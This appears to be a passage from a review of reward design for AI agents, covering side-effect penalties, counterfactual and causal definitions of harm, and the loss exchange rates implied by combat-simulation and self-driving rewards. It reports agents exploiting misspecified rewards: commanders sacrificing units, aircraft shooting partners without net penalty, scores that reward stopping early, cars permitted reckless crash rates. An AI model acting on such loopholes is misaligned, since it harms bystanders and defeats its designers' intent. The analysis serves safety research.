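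The 2020 paper adds a case in which the stepwise baseline fails to prevent a delayed side effect. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent is penalised for the future broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to do so. In a baseline that runs from the start, the door stays shut and the vase intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start. But the same baseline makes the other agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent undoes an effect of its own, and deciding which effect should stay requires knowing the purpose of the task.

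Their future-task method uses a baseline policy, such as always standing still, to remove the incentive to interfere. They define the incentive precisely. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent earns only the bonus. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has a reason to interfere. The basic bonus fails this test, because a saved dish keeps tasks involving the dish possible. The corrected version replaces the number of steps with

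$$\max\big(N_i(s),\,N_i(s')\big)$$

where s′ is the state that the baseline policy would have reached by now. The agent gets credit for a future task only if it would still be possible from s′, and no more credit than the baseline policy would get. The baseline policy therefore always earns the highest possible bonus. Krakovna and colleagues prove this for worlds without chance.

The table shows the average number of times per episode that each agent took the food or caused a side effect. In the box world, which comes from Leike and colleagues, the agent can leave a box stuck in a corner. In the coin worlds, it can do the same to two or three boxes while it collects coins, which then disappear.

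| Bonus | Food | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world. Estimating the bonus with a neural network is less reliable, but with that method the agent took the food in 64% of episodes without a baseline and 5% with one. None of these worlds tests for offsetting. In worlds without randomness, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline that runs from the start, so the agent would probably put a rescued vase back.

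The way the researchers chose β also limits what these experiments can show about harm to people. In the 2018 tests, they picked the β that did best on a hidden score that already accounted for the side effect. A designer worried about unforeseen harm has no such score. In the 2020 tests, they used the highest β at which the agent still completed its task. This is harmless when a safe route exists, but if a robot could deliver its parcel only by injuring someone, this procedure would lower β until the robot injured that person to make the delivery.

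### Disturbance is not harm

The main objection to a general penalty is that it measures change, which is often harmless. Suppose the room also contains a person, who is either well or permanently injured. Injuring the person makes half of all states unreachable, as breaking a vase does, so relative reachability gives either act a penalty of 0.5. The penalty also depends on the order of events. If the agent has already broken three vases, only an eighth of the states remain reachable, and injuring the person adds a penalty of 0.0625.

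Relative reachability may not penalise a broken leg that heals. With the discount factor γ_r set to 1, it counts only irreversible changes, and the agent can get back to every earlier state by waiting for the leg to mend. Setting γ_r below 1 adds a penalty for the delay, but the penalty is the same for any other change that takes as long to reverse. Attainable utility depends on which reward functions the designer includes, and the injury may not register if none of them has anything to do with the person.

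Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some states far more than others, and suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. An injured person could then count for much more than a broken vase. But somebody would have to decide how much each change matters, which a general penalty for side effects was meant to avoid.

*RLVP* (2026) continues the research on named harms, with rules for penalising specific violations that a program can check. The penalty should never be the main thing the agent learns from, because an agent can avoid every violation by doing nothing useful. With a penalty and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run. The full method also gives credit for complying, starts from examples of compliant behaviour and reduces the extra terms over time. It consistently produced high task success with almost no violations.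 Osei's cleaning robot also seems to have needed examples of good behaviour.

For injuries, a named penalty seems better, because it lets the designer penalise an injury far more heavily than a broken vase. A general penalty for side effects is more useful as an addition, to cover those that nobody thought to list.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

Naming injuries still leaves open when an agent has harmed someone. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with others. The most widely accepted account is that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula:

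$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P\big(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y\big)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

The agent took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. U is how well off the person is, and ā is a default action the designer chooses for comparison. The formula averages over what would have happened under the default, counting only the cases where the person would have been better off.

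Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. A penalty on deaths cannot separate the two treatments, but doctors prefer the first. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. The agent then maximises

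$$U-\lambda h$$

which is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2. Any positive λ favours treatment 1.

This has the same form as an ordinary harm penalty, except that h counts only the injuries that would not have happened under the default. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference matters. If an objective depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, as a reward minus a penalty for each injury does, then under mild conditions the world can change so that an agent maximising it does needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. Harm is needless if another action would have left the person at least as well off on average, with less harm. The theorem relies on their definition of harm, however, and someone who cares only about how many patients die will see nothing wrong with treatment 2.

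The formula also depends on what would have happened to each patient without treatment, which no trial can observe. A trial can show that 50% survive untreated and 80% survive treatment 2. If all the patients who die from treatment 2 would have died anyway, its harm is 0, and if all of them would have lived, its harm is 0.2. The figure of 0.1 assumes that an allergy to the drug is unrelated to how well a patient resists the disease. With a good model, the method can be useful. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing 2% of the benefit.

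Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default level of wellbeing, d, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below d and causes this outcome in place of a better one. To decide what caused what, their test changes the action and may hold other facts as they actually were. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, whose expanded version appeared in 2026, define the amount of harm as the largest value, over the better outcomes o′ that the action prevented in this sense, of

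$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\}$$

where u is the person's utility and o is what happened. For the two treatments they set d at being cured. Treatment 2 then causes every death that follows it, for a harm of 20%. Treatment 1 causes a death whenever treatment 2 would have saved the patient, which makes 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. By the same reckoning, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46%, because at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those who die.

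| Choice | Survive | Harm with no treatment as default | Harm with being cured as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so seems preferable to one who uses treatment 2. That follows if the only aim is to minimise harm. But an agent that maximises U − λh also takes into account the benefit of treatment, and it prefers treatment 2 to no treatment as long as λ is below 3. Richens and colleagues object to the other definition on the grounds that medicine usually measures a drug's harm against no treatment, not against the best choice for each patient.

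### Failing to help, and harm that was coming anyway

Suppose a delivery robot passes someone who has collapsed and doesn't call for help. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, the robot has done harm if its default action is to call, but not if its default is to carry on with the delivery. Under Beckers and colleagues' rival definition, the answer depends on whether the person's default level of wellbeing is good health or the state in which the robot found them. Both groups treat this flexibility as a strength. In Beckers and colleagues' example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

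The choice of default therefore determines whether the robot has a duty to help. *RLVP* settles this with a rule that penalises the agent's actions but never its omissions. The rule is simple, but a robot trained under it needs some other incentive to help, such as by calling an ambulance.

Harm is harder to measure when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose one robot knocks a pedestrian down a moment before a second robot would have hit her just as hard. Without the first robot she would have been no better off, so the basic formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues, who use two thieves as their example, get the right answer by counting only the direct effect of the first act. In the robot case, that means holding fixed the fact that the second robot never hit her. But somebody has to decide, case by case, which effects to leave out. The causal definition handles this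 automatically, because its test may hold any actual fact fixed.

Because of that freedom, the causal definition can also count innocent behaviour as harmful. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier who is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy marksman will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second marksman kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if the test holds fixed that the first marksman didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer as having harmed the soldier. A penalty based on this definition would therefore discourage some innocent behaviour, though one based on the basic formula would miss some real harm.

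The judgement also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its owner, Bob. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified if the only other option was to hit the stationary car, which would have left Bob worse off. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved safely. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows exactly where they disagree. In the worst case, the time needed to apply the definition probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small, while Richens and colleagues think the computation time rules out most machine learning, including their own drug model, in which the dose can take any value.

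### Other people's welfare

Both definitions assume that the agent has a number for how well off each person is. *Be Considerate* (2022), by Parand Alamdari and colleagues, suggests a possible source for these numbers. The agent estimates the future return that others around it can expect, given their own aims, and its reward includes those returns as well as its own. The designer sets how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others.

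In the sushi restaurant, such an agent would leave the dish alone because the customer wants to eat it, and it would need no baseline to account for the dish disappearing. It would also receive no penalty for breaking a vase that nobody cares about. This approach fits the idea of harm much better than counting lost states does. However, the agent has to know what people want. Its model is most likely to leave out bystanders, and harming anyone it leaves out carries no penalty.

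Adding up returns also allows one person's gain to offset another's injury. Penalising only losses prevents that, but who bears the losses may still matter. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do the same harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, while the other harms only members of one poor minority. They propose adding a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. The groups have to be named in advance, so a delivery company whose injuries all happen in one district would be penalised only if someone had listed that district.

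### Harm that several agents cause together

Two robots can hit a pedestrian at the same instant, each hard enough to injure her. She would still have been injured if only one of them had hit her, so the causal definition counts the two together as the cause, but neither robot alone. If each robot is penalised only for the harm it causes alone, neither is penalised.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots that cause no harm individually but do so as a group. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf can use a narrow corridor without trouble, but several at once block it for the people who work there. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates a side-effect penalty R_N for the combined plans and divides it among the robots. Each robot then plans again with two objectives in lexicographic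 order, first completing its task and second reducing its share of the penalty.

The share depends on how much the robot could have reduced the penalty by changing something it controls, such as the size of its shelf:

$$b_i=\tfrac12\Big(R_N^*+\epsilon+R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\Big),\qquad B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R_N(s)$$

The minimum is over the states that robot i could have brought about while everything else stayed the same. R* is the largest possible penalty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose R* is 10 and the current penalty is 6. Robot A could have lowered it to 2, and robot B could not have changed it. Their values of b are 7 and 5, so A receives a penalty of 3.5 and B receives 2.5. B's penalty is large even though it could not have prevented the harm, because R* is part of the calculation of every robot's share. In a group of 25 with only one robot like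 A, that robot would receive 5.5% of the penalty and each of the others 3.9%. The method favours robots that are already doing their best, but only slightly in a large group.

In simulations of underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse, the method nevertheless reduced side effects more than the methods it was compared with, even when only half the robots changed their plans. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran two real robots on a delivery task whose layout made some side effects unavoidable. The table gives the share of states with side effects.

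| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| Each robot ignores side effects | 40.3% |
| Penalty based on each robot's difference to the total | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| Blame assignment, extended to new situations by learning | 10.3% |

The considerate reward did worse than ignoring side effects, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian had adapted it to robots that act at the same time, so this result is weak evidence about the original method.

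The side effects in these tests were damaged coral, kitchen smells and blocked corridors. Two design choices would need to change before the method could protect people from injury. First, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved. This suits a blocked corridor, which an eleventh robot hardly makes worse, but an eleventh injury is as bad as the first. Second, the method puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects, so some side effects remained even when every robot changed its plan. The monitor also needs a model of the side effects and their penalties, from its designer or from human feedback, so people still have to specify which effects are harmful.

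## How much one loss counts against another in military and driving scores

Once a designer has decided which harms matter, each one needs a penalty, because a harm without one is left out of the score. If a score takes off 10 points for a lost vehicle and 2 for an injured bystander, it makes one lost vehicle count as much as five injured bystanders, whether or not anybody intended that.

Combat simulations are a good source for how much one loss counts against another, because researchers publish the points they use. Most of these simulations are built to test algorithms or study battles, not to control real weapons, so a missing penalty for civilian harm doesn't mean that anyone would leave it out of a fielded system.

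### What combat models count

A traditional measure is the loss-exchange ratio, which is enemy losses divided by one's own. The higher the ratio, the more enemy losses it takes to offset one more of one's own. A force that has destroyed 20 vehicles and lost 4 has a ratio of 5, so it must destroy five more to keep that ratio after its next loss. A force that has destroyed 8 and lost 4 needs to destroy only two more. The ratio leaves out civilians and counts a soldier killed by friendly fire the same as one killed by the enemy.

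Later models let analysts combine several measures. ISAAC, a simple model of land combat from the 1990s, moves small agents around a grid according to rules about whom to approach and whom to avoid. In *A Concise User's Guide to ISAAC-FL* (1997), Ilachinski, who developed the model for the US Marine Corps, defines the success of a mission as

$$F = a_1m_1 + a_2m_2 + \dots + a_{10}m_{10}$$

where each m is a measure of performance and each a is a weight that the user sets between 0 and 100. Three of the measures concern losses: own casualties, enemy casualties and the ratio of survivors. Two count friendly-fire hits, one on each side, and the enemy's hits on its own troops improve the score. The other five concern time and position. None concerns civilians.

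A user who gives weight to own casualties but none to friendly-fire hits treats a soldier's death the same no matter who caused it. If all the loss measures have some weight, a friendly-fire death can lower three of them at once, so its total penalty is the sum of three terms.

The weights alone don't determine how much one loss counts against another. ISAAC puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separate setting determines how steeply it falls from best to worst. The guide's sample file uses a quadratic fall and a side of 35 agents. If the casualty measure is the square of the share that survives, the first death lowers it by 69/1,225 and the last by 1/1,225. The first death then counts 69 times as much as the last, which is easy to overlook when choosing the weights.

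ISAAC's successor, EINSTein, can search for the squad behaviour that best meets the user's goals. In *EINSTein Goes to War*, Fredlake and Wang (2008) give maximising Red casualties and minimising Blue ones as examples, and mention that such goals may be hard to define accurately. They also describe an EINSTein study of urban fighting in which the buildings were a regular grid of uninhabited obstacles that blocked movement and sight.

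This wasn't technically necessary, since OneSAF, another simulation that Fredlake and Wang describe, has more than 25 sides, so two tribes can both be friendly to Blue and hostile to each other. Some research on artillery in cities does count collateral damage and friendly-fire deaths. It lists every option that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another, rather than combining the measures in a weighted sum, so whoever picks from the list decides how much each measure counts against the others.

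### Points for artificial commanders

In reinforcement learning, weights like these become the reward. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, trained an artificial commander on TigerClaw, a battle scenario they built in the video game StarCraft II. A Blue force has to cross a dry riverbed and defeat a Red force. The commander gets +10 for each enemy unit it destroys, −10 for each unit it loses, +10 for crossing the riverbed and −10 for going back. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, reuse the scenario and specify that the points for crossing are also counted per unit. They also use a second map that keeps only the points for losses.

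Losing a unit therefore cancels the points gained by destroying an enemy unit or by getting a unit across the riverbed. A unit that crosses and then perishes scores zero in total, the same as one that stays behind and survives. If it destroys one enemy unit before it perishes, it scores 10. Every unit is worth 10, however many people are in it.

Goecks and colleagues write that trained policies will sacrifice their own assets for a higher final reward, which a human commander might not accept. The penalty for losses is meant to prevent this, but the researchers find it hard to balance against the other goals.

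They also ran the scenario in OpSim, a military planning simulator, with a different reward. Destroying an enemy unit adds 1 point and losing a unit subtracts 1, while damaging an enemy unit adds half a point and having a unit damaged subtracts half. The commander also loses 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre from the goal. Spending ten steps 10 km away therefore subtracts as much as losing a unit, so the length of a step affects how much a lost unit counts relative to time spent away from the goal.

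In tests, the trained commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4, a loss-exchange ratio of 21. A commander that followed expert rules lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4, a ratio of about 1.4. A one-for-one rate need not lead to one-for-one losses, because the rate matters only when the agent must trade one kind of loss against the other. A plan that is better on both counts will score higher under almost any weights. Good average results therefore don't show that the rate is acceptable, since only situations that force a trade-off show what the agent would sacrifice.

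Atlatl, a combat simulation from the Naval Postgraduate School, puts a more explicit value on territory. As Black and Darken (2024) explain in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, each unit starts with 100 strength points, and the score changes by 1 for each point that either side loses. A unit that falls below 50 leaves the game, and the other side gets its remaining points. Damage that takes a unit from 50 to 49 therefore changes the score by 50 points, as much as all the earlier damage to that unit. Holding a city earns 24 points per phase, so holding one for just over four phases offsets the loss of a full-strength unit. The cities have no inhabitants, and the score adds no penalty for fighting in them.

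An exchange rate can also change during a mission. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes training an agent that takes its priority from an operator in ordinary language. The operator can ask it to attack as quickly as possible or to keep its own losses as low as possible, and each priority has its own reward. The operator's choice therefore sets an exchange rate between time and losses, though the operator never sees the number. Möbius and colleagues warn that units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may put that ahead of avoiding casualties. Both demonstrated priorities concern the agent's own side, so an operator who wanted to spare a village would need another priority with its own reward.

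### The price of shooting down a friend

In the air combat simulation in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), an aircraft earns between 1 and 2 points for shooting down an opponent. It loses 2 points if an opponent shoots it down, 2 if it shoots down an aircraft on its own side and 5 if it flies off the map.

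Selmonaj and colleagues wanted a loss or a friendly-fire kill to outweigh a kill. This nearly holds for a single kill, whose reward at most cancels the penalty. But two kills and one friendly loss add up to between 0 and +2, so an aircraft in a two-against-two fight can shoot down both opponents and its own partner without a net penalty.

The penalty for leaving the map is 5, two and a half times the penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues chose a large number so that the penalty would affect learning even though aircraft leave the map less often. They also wanted it to exceed the reward for two kills. The penalty is there to help training, much like a shaping reward, and nobody involved thinks leaving the map is two and a half times as bad as shooting down a friend. But the agent receives only the number, so it will risk hitting a friendly aircraft to avoid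 leaving the map.

A second program, the commander, assigns each aircraft a target or orders it to escape. It receives 1 for a kill, −1 for a lost aircraft, −2 for one that leaves the map, and plus or minus 0.1 for good and bad orders. It has no separate penalty for friendly fire. If the −1 covers aircraft shot down by their own side, friendly fire is penalized like any other loss, and otherwise it isn't penalized at all. Either way, the reward doesn't specifically train the commander to keep friendly aircraft out of each other's line of fire.

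Selmonaj and colleagues also tested a stronger penalty, in which the victim of friendly fire loses 2 as well, so the team loses 4 per incident. Friendly-fire incidents decreased, but draws increased notably. They concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and kept the milder penalty.

This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a win. A team wins if it destroys all its opponents, even if one of its aircraft shot down its own partner on the way. Killing a friend therefore doesn't lower the score in itself, and the stronger penalty could have come out ahead only by winning more fights. The test shows that sparing friends reduced wins, but whether that was worthwhile depends on how much a friend is worth, which the evaluation leaves out.

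In another version, each aircraft received its own reward plus half of its teammates' rewards. Losing a teammate to the enemy therefore lowered an aircraft's reward by half as much as its own loss did, whereas under the basic reward it had no effect. This version won least often, which Selmonaj and colleagues attributed to one type of aircraft learning less when it could benefit from the other's success. No version included civilians, because the map contained only the two teams.

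### Casualty cut-offs in military doctrine

US doctrine uses estimates and approval thresholds to deal with the risk of killing civilians in real strikes. A 2009 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, divides collateral damage estimation into five levels of increasing detail. Only the fifth produces an expected number of civilian casualties. Planners calculated this number from population densities and compared it with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a figure set for the operation. If the estimate was higher, the decision went to a more senior authority.

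During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of the Secretary of Defense. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved all of them. The United States has reportedly since stopped using a fixed cut-off, though it still estimates collateral damage.

The cut-off was much weaker than the harm limit in a constrained Markov decision process, because it applied to one strike at a time. A hundred strikes with 29 expected deaths each would have stayed below it and killed 2,900 people on average. The cut-off also determined only who had to decide on a strike, so strikes above it could go ahead with approval, and those below it could still be disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

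Anyone who used the estimate as a harm penalty would also have to add the harms it leaves out. The 2009 method doesn't account for weapons that malfunction, or for people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. These are some of the most common ways bystanders get hurt, and the penalty would be zero for all of them.

### An army's own soldiers and other people's civilians

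A cut-off for civilian deaths doesn't settle how much danger soldiers should accept to prevent them. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed that a state fighting terrorists should first protect its own citizens, then foreign civilians in territory it effectively controls, then its own soldiers, and then foreign civilians in territory it doesn't control.

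Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state owes him a good reason for risking his life. In areas the state doesn't control, they say, it isn't responsible for separating terrorists from their neighbours, and the terrorists who fight from among them are to blame for the danger. The army must still warn these civilians where it can, keep harm to them low and respect proportionality.

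The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered in the New York Review of Books in 2009. They argue that the distinction that matters is between people who fight and people who don't, whichever state they belong to. In their view, terrorists attack this distinction, and an army also weakens it by ranking its soldiers above the other side's civilians. They imagine that Hezbollah has captured an Israeli kibbutz. The civilians caught there might be Israelis, foreign volunteers, foreign protesters or Lebanese villagers, and they think soldiers should accept the same risk for all of them. They agree that this risk has a limit but give no figure.

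Suppose an army can carry out an operation on foot, with 0.2 expected deaths among its soldiers and 0.5 among foreign civilians, or from a distance, with 0.1 expected deaths among its soldiers and 3 among the civilians. Operating from a distance means 0.1 fewer expected soldier deaths and 2.5 more expected civilian deaths, so an army that chooses it values one soldier's life at least as much as 25 civilians' lives. Kasher and Yadlin's order of priorities, applied strictly, favours operating from a distance in territory the state doesn't control, unless the harm is disproportionate. Margalit and Walzer would ask whether the army would do the same if the civilians were its own citizens.

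Kasher and Yadlin's proposal, written as an objective, is a lexicographic order in which the rank of foreign civilians depends on who controls the territory. Margalit and Walzer require equal weights for all bystanders and don't specify a weight for soldiers. A designer can't satisfy both, and can't determine by simulation which is right.

The disagreement largely disappears for an uncrewed vehicle, because Kasher and Yadlin argue for protecting soldiers on the grounds that they are citizens, which a machine is not. A reward that subtracts the same 10 points for any lost unit, crewed or not, gives hardware a priority that neither side defends.

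### Collisions in driving scores

Designers of self-driving cars also have to weigh harm to passengers against harm to people outside the car, but many driving rewards don't distinguish between victims. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest rewards subtract a fixed amount for any collision, so a low-speed bump gets the same penalty as hitting pedestrians at high speed. These rewards also score near misses the same as careful driving. Some of the other rewards they reviewed have separate penalties for hitting pedestrians, vehicles and fixed obstacles. Others depend on the damage, which a simulator can calculate but a real car can hardly measure.

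One of the rewards uses the car's speed v at the moment of the collision:

$$r = -x\,(v^2+0.5)$$

If v is in metres per second, the penalty for a collision at 15 m/s is about 150 times the penalty for one at 1 m/s. If v is in kilometres per hour, the ratio for the same two collisions is 217, because the 0.5 added to v² matters less. The relative penalty therefore depends on the choice of units. The penalty doesn't depend on what the car hits, so hitting a child counts the same as hitting a wall at the same speed.

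Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that varies with severity and the type of victim, and a continuous penalty for risky driving. They know of no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward function could use, so every team has to choose its own numbers.

The CARLA leaderboard, a public competition based on the driving simulator CARLA, multiplies penalties instead of adding them. In its original form, an agent's score is the percentage of the route it completes times a factor for every infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. An agent that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, the same as one that stops halfway without any infractions. Running two red lights gives a factor of 0.49, slightly worse than hitting a pedestrian.

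On long routes, the multiplication also rewards giving up. Suppose an agent hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route. It scores 6 after the first tenth, 7.2 after the second and 6.5 after the third, and if it drives to the end it scores 0.6. It does best by stopping after a fifth of the way. The organisers later replaced the product with

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\,n_j}$$

where n is the number of infractions of each kind, and c is 1 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. Under this formula, the same agent's score keeps rising and reaches 12.5 at the end. A first infraction costs about as much as before, but it now takes two and a half red lights to equal a pedestrian.

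Both formulas penalize each additional victim less than the one before. Under the newer formula, the first pedestrian hit lowers the factor by 0.5, the second by 0.17 and the tenth by less than 0.01. This may not matter much for ranking agents that seldom hit anyone. If the formula were used as a training reward, however, an agent that had already caused several accidents would lose almost nothing by causing another.

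### Sharing risk between passengers and others

In 2017, Germany's government ethics commission on automated driving issued rules that cover harm to passengers and bystanders. Under these rules, a car must not choose between victims by age, sex or other personal features, and people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp (2023) turned ethical principles into a working planner in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. For each path the car could take, the planner estimates the risk to each person involved as the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm. It then scores the path with a weighted sum whose terms include the total risk, how unequally the risk falls on different people, and how badly off the worst-off person would be. In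 addition to these penalties, the planner sets a maximum acceptable risk.

Suppose one path puts a risk of 0.2 per million on the passenger and 1.0 on a cyclist, while another puts 0.7 on each. The first has the lower total, 1.2 against 1.4, but it leaves a gap of 0.8 between the two people. If only the total and the gap count, the planner prefers the second path when its weight on inequality is more than a quarter of its weight on total risk. These weights trade the amount of harm against its distribution, which none of the military scores includes.

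### Money as a common unit

A single score can combine deaths, vehicle damage and delays if each has a dollar value. The US Department of Transportation's guidance for 2024 values preventing one death at $13.7 million, based on research into how much more people earn in slightly more dangerous jobs. A serious injury counts as 10.5% of a death and a minor one as 0.3%, so about 333 minor injuries equal one death. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving one minute offsets about a one-in-41-million risk of killing someone.

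These numbers have a large advantage over a penalty weight of 10 or 1,000 because people outside the project can check them against other decisions, such as whether to rebuild a junction. They can then object if a car's reward implies a far lower value. The department also uses the same value for everyone, regardless of age or income.

But the price put on a death depends on what the money is for. US commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could pay up to $2,500 in condolence for a civilian's death, while the family of a US soldier who dies on duty receives a $100,000 gratuity. Neither payment is meant to measure the value of a life. A designer who based penalty weights on these payments would count one soldier's death as equal to 40 civilian deaths, whereas a designer who used the transport figure would give a soldier's death and a civilian's the same weight.

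### The implied exchange rates

The table compares single events and ignores discounting. "No term" means that the score doesn't include harm to civilians at all.

| Score | What one loss equals | Civilians or bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| ISAAC (Ilachinski) | Depends on the user's weights and the steepness setting | No term |
| TigerClaw (Goecks and colleagues) | One own unit = one enemy unit = one unit's crossing | No term |
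| OpSim (Goecks and colleagues) | One own unit = one enemy unit = ten steps at 10 km from the goal | No term |
| Atlatl (Black and Darken) | One own unit = one enemy unit = a city for 4.2 phases | No term |
| Air combat, single aircraft (Selmonaj and colleagues) | One friend shot down = one to two opponents = 0.4 exits from the map | No term |
| Air combat, commander (Selmonaj and colleagues) | One lost aircraft = one opponent = half an exit from the map | No term |
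| US cut-off value, Iraq 2003 | No fixed rate | Up to 30 expected deaths per strike before the Secretary of Defense had to approve |
| Speed-based collision penalty (Abouelazm and colleagues) | One collision at 15 m/s = 150 at 1 m/s | Same as hitting an object |
| CARLA, original formula | One vehicle hit = 40% of the route | One pedestrian hit = half the route = 1.9 red lights |
| CARLA, revised formula | One vehicle hit = 41% of the route | One pedestrian hit = half the route = 2.5 red lights |
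| US transport guidance | One death = 9.5 serious injuries = $13.7 million | Same as anyone else |

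## What agents do when the penalty weight changes

An exchange rate between harm and reward determines how much risk an agent will run, and a designer can work out that risk before training anything. Knox and colleagues do so for cars by comparing three imaginary trips: the car arrives, crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking space. Write G for the total reward of a trip and p for the probability of arriving. Driving and staying parked score equally when

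$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

At this indifference point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crash comes half a trip later, so the distance per collision is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)\times\text{trip length}$$

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and a collision deducts 100 points. Arriving is worth 10, crashing halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked is worth 0. Driving and staying parked have the same average score when the car completes 9.5 trips per crash, or has one collision per 100 km. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the trip, because 100 km of driving always earns enough points to offset one collision. A designer who wants the car to stay parked until it can drive a million kilometres per collision needs a penalty of a million points.

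### Published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues closely studied ten published reward functions, nine of which gave enough detail to compare crashing halfway through a trip with staying parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. This happens whenever the reward for half a trip exceeds the collision penalty. Even the penalty of 100 is too small on a 300 km trip, because the car collects a reward of 150 before it crashes.

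The other two ranked the trips correctly but still allowed far too many crashes. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. That driver's crash rate is a rough estimate, which Knox and colleagues got by multiplying the age group's rate by 37. Compared with a sober driver of that age, the strictest reward allowed about 74,000 times as many crashes. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.

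These numbers probably don't reflect anyone's considered view of acceptable risk. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove well enough. Weights chosen this way suit one learning algorithm in one simulator after a certain amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers then train the final agent longer, and a better-trained agent may learn reckless driving that the reward already allowed.

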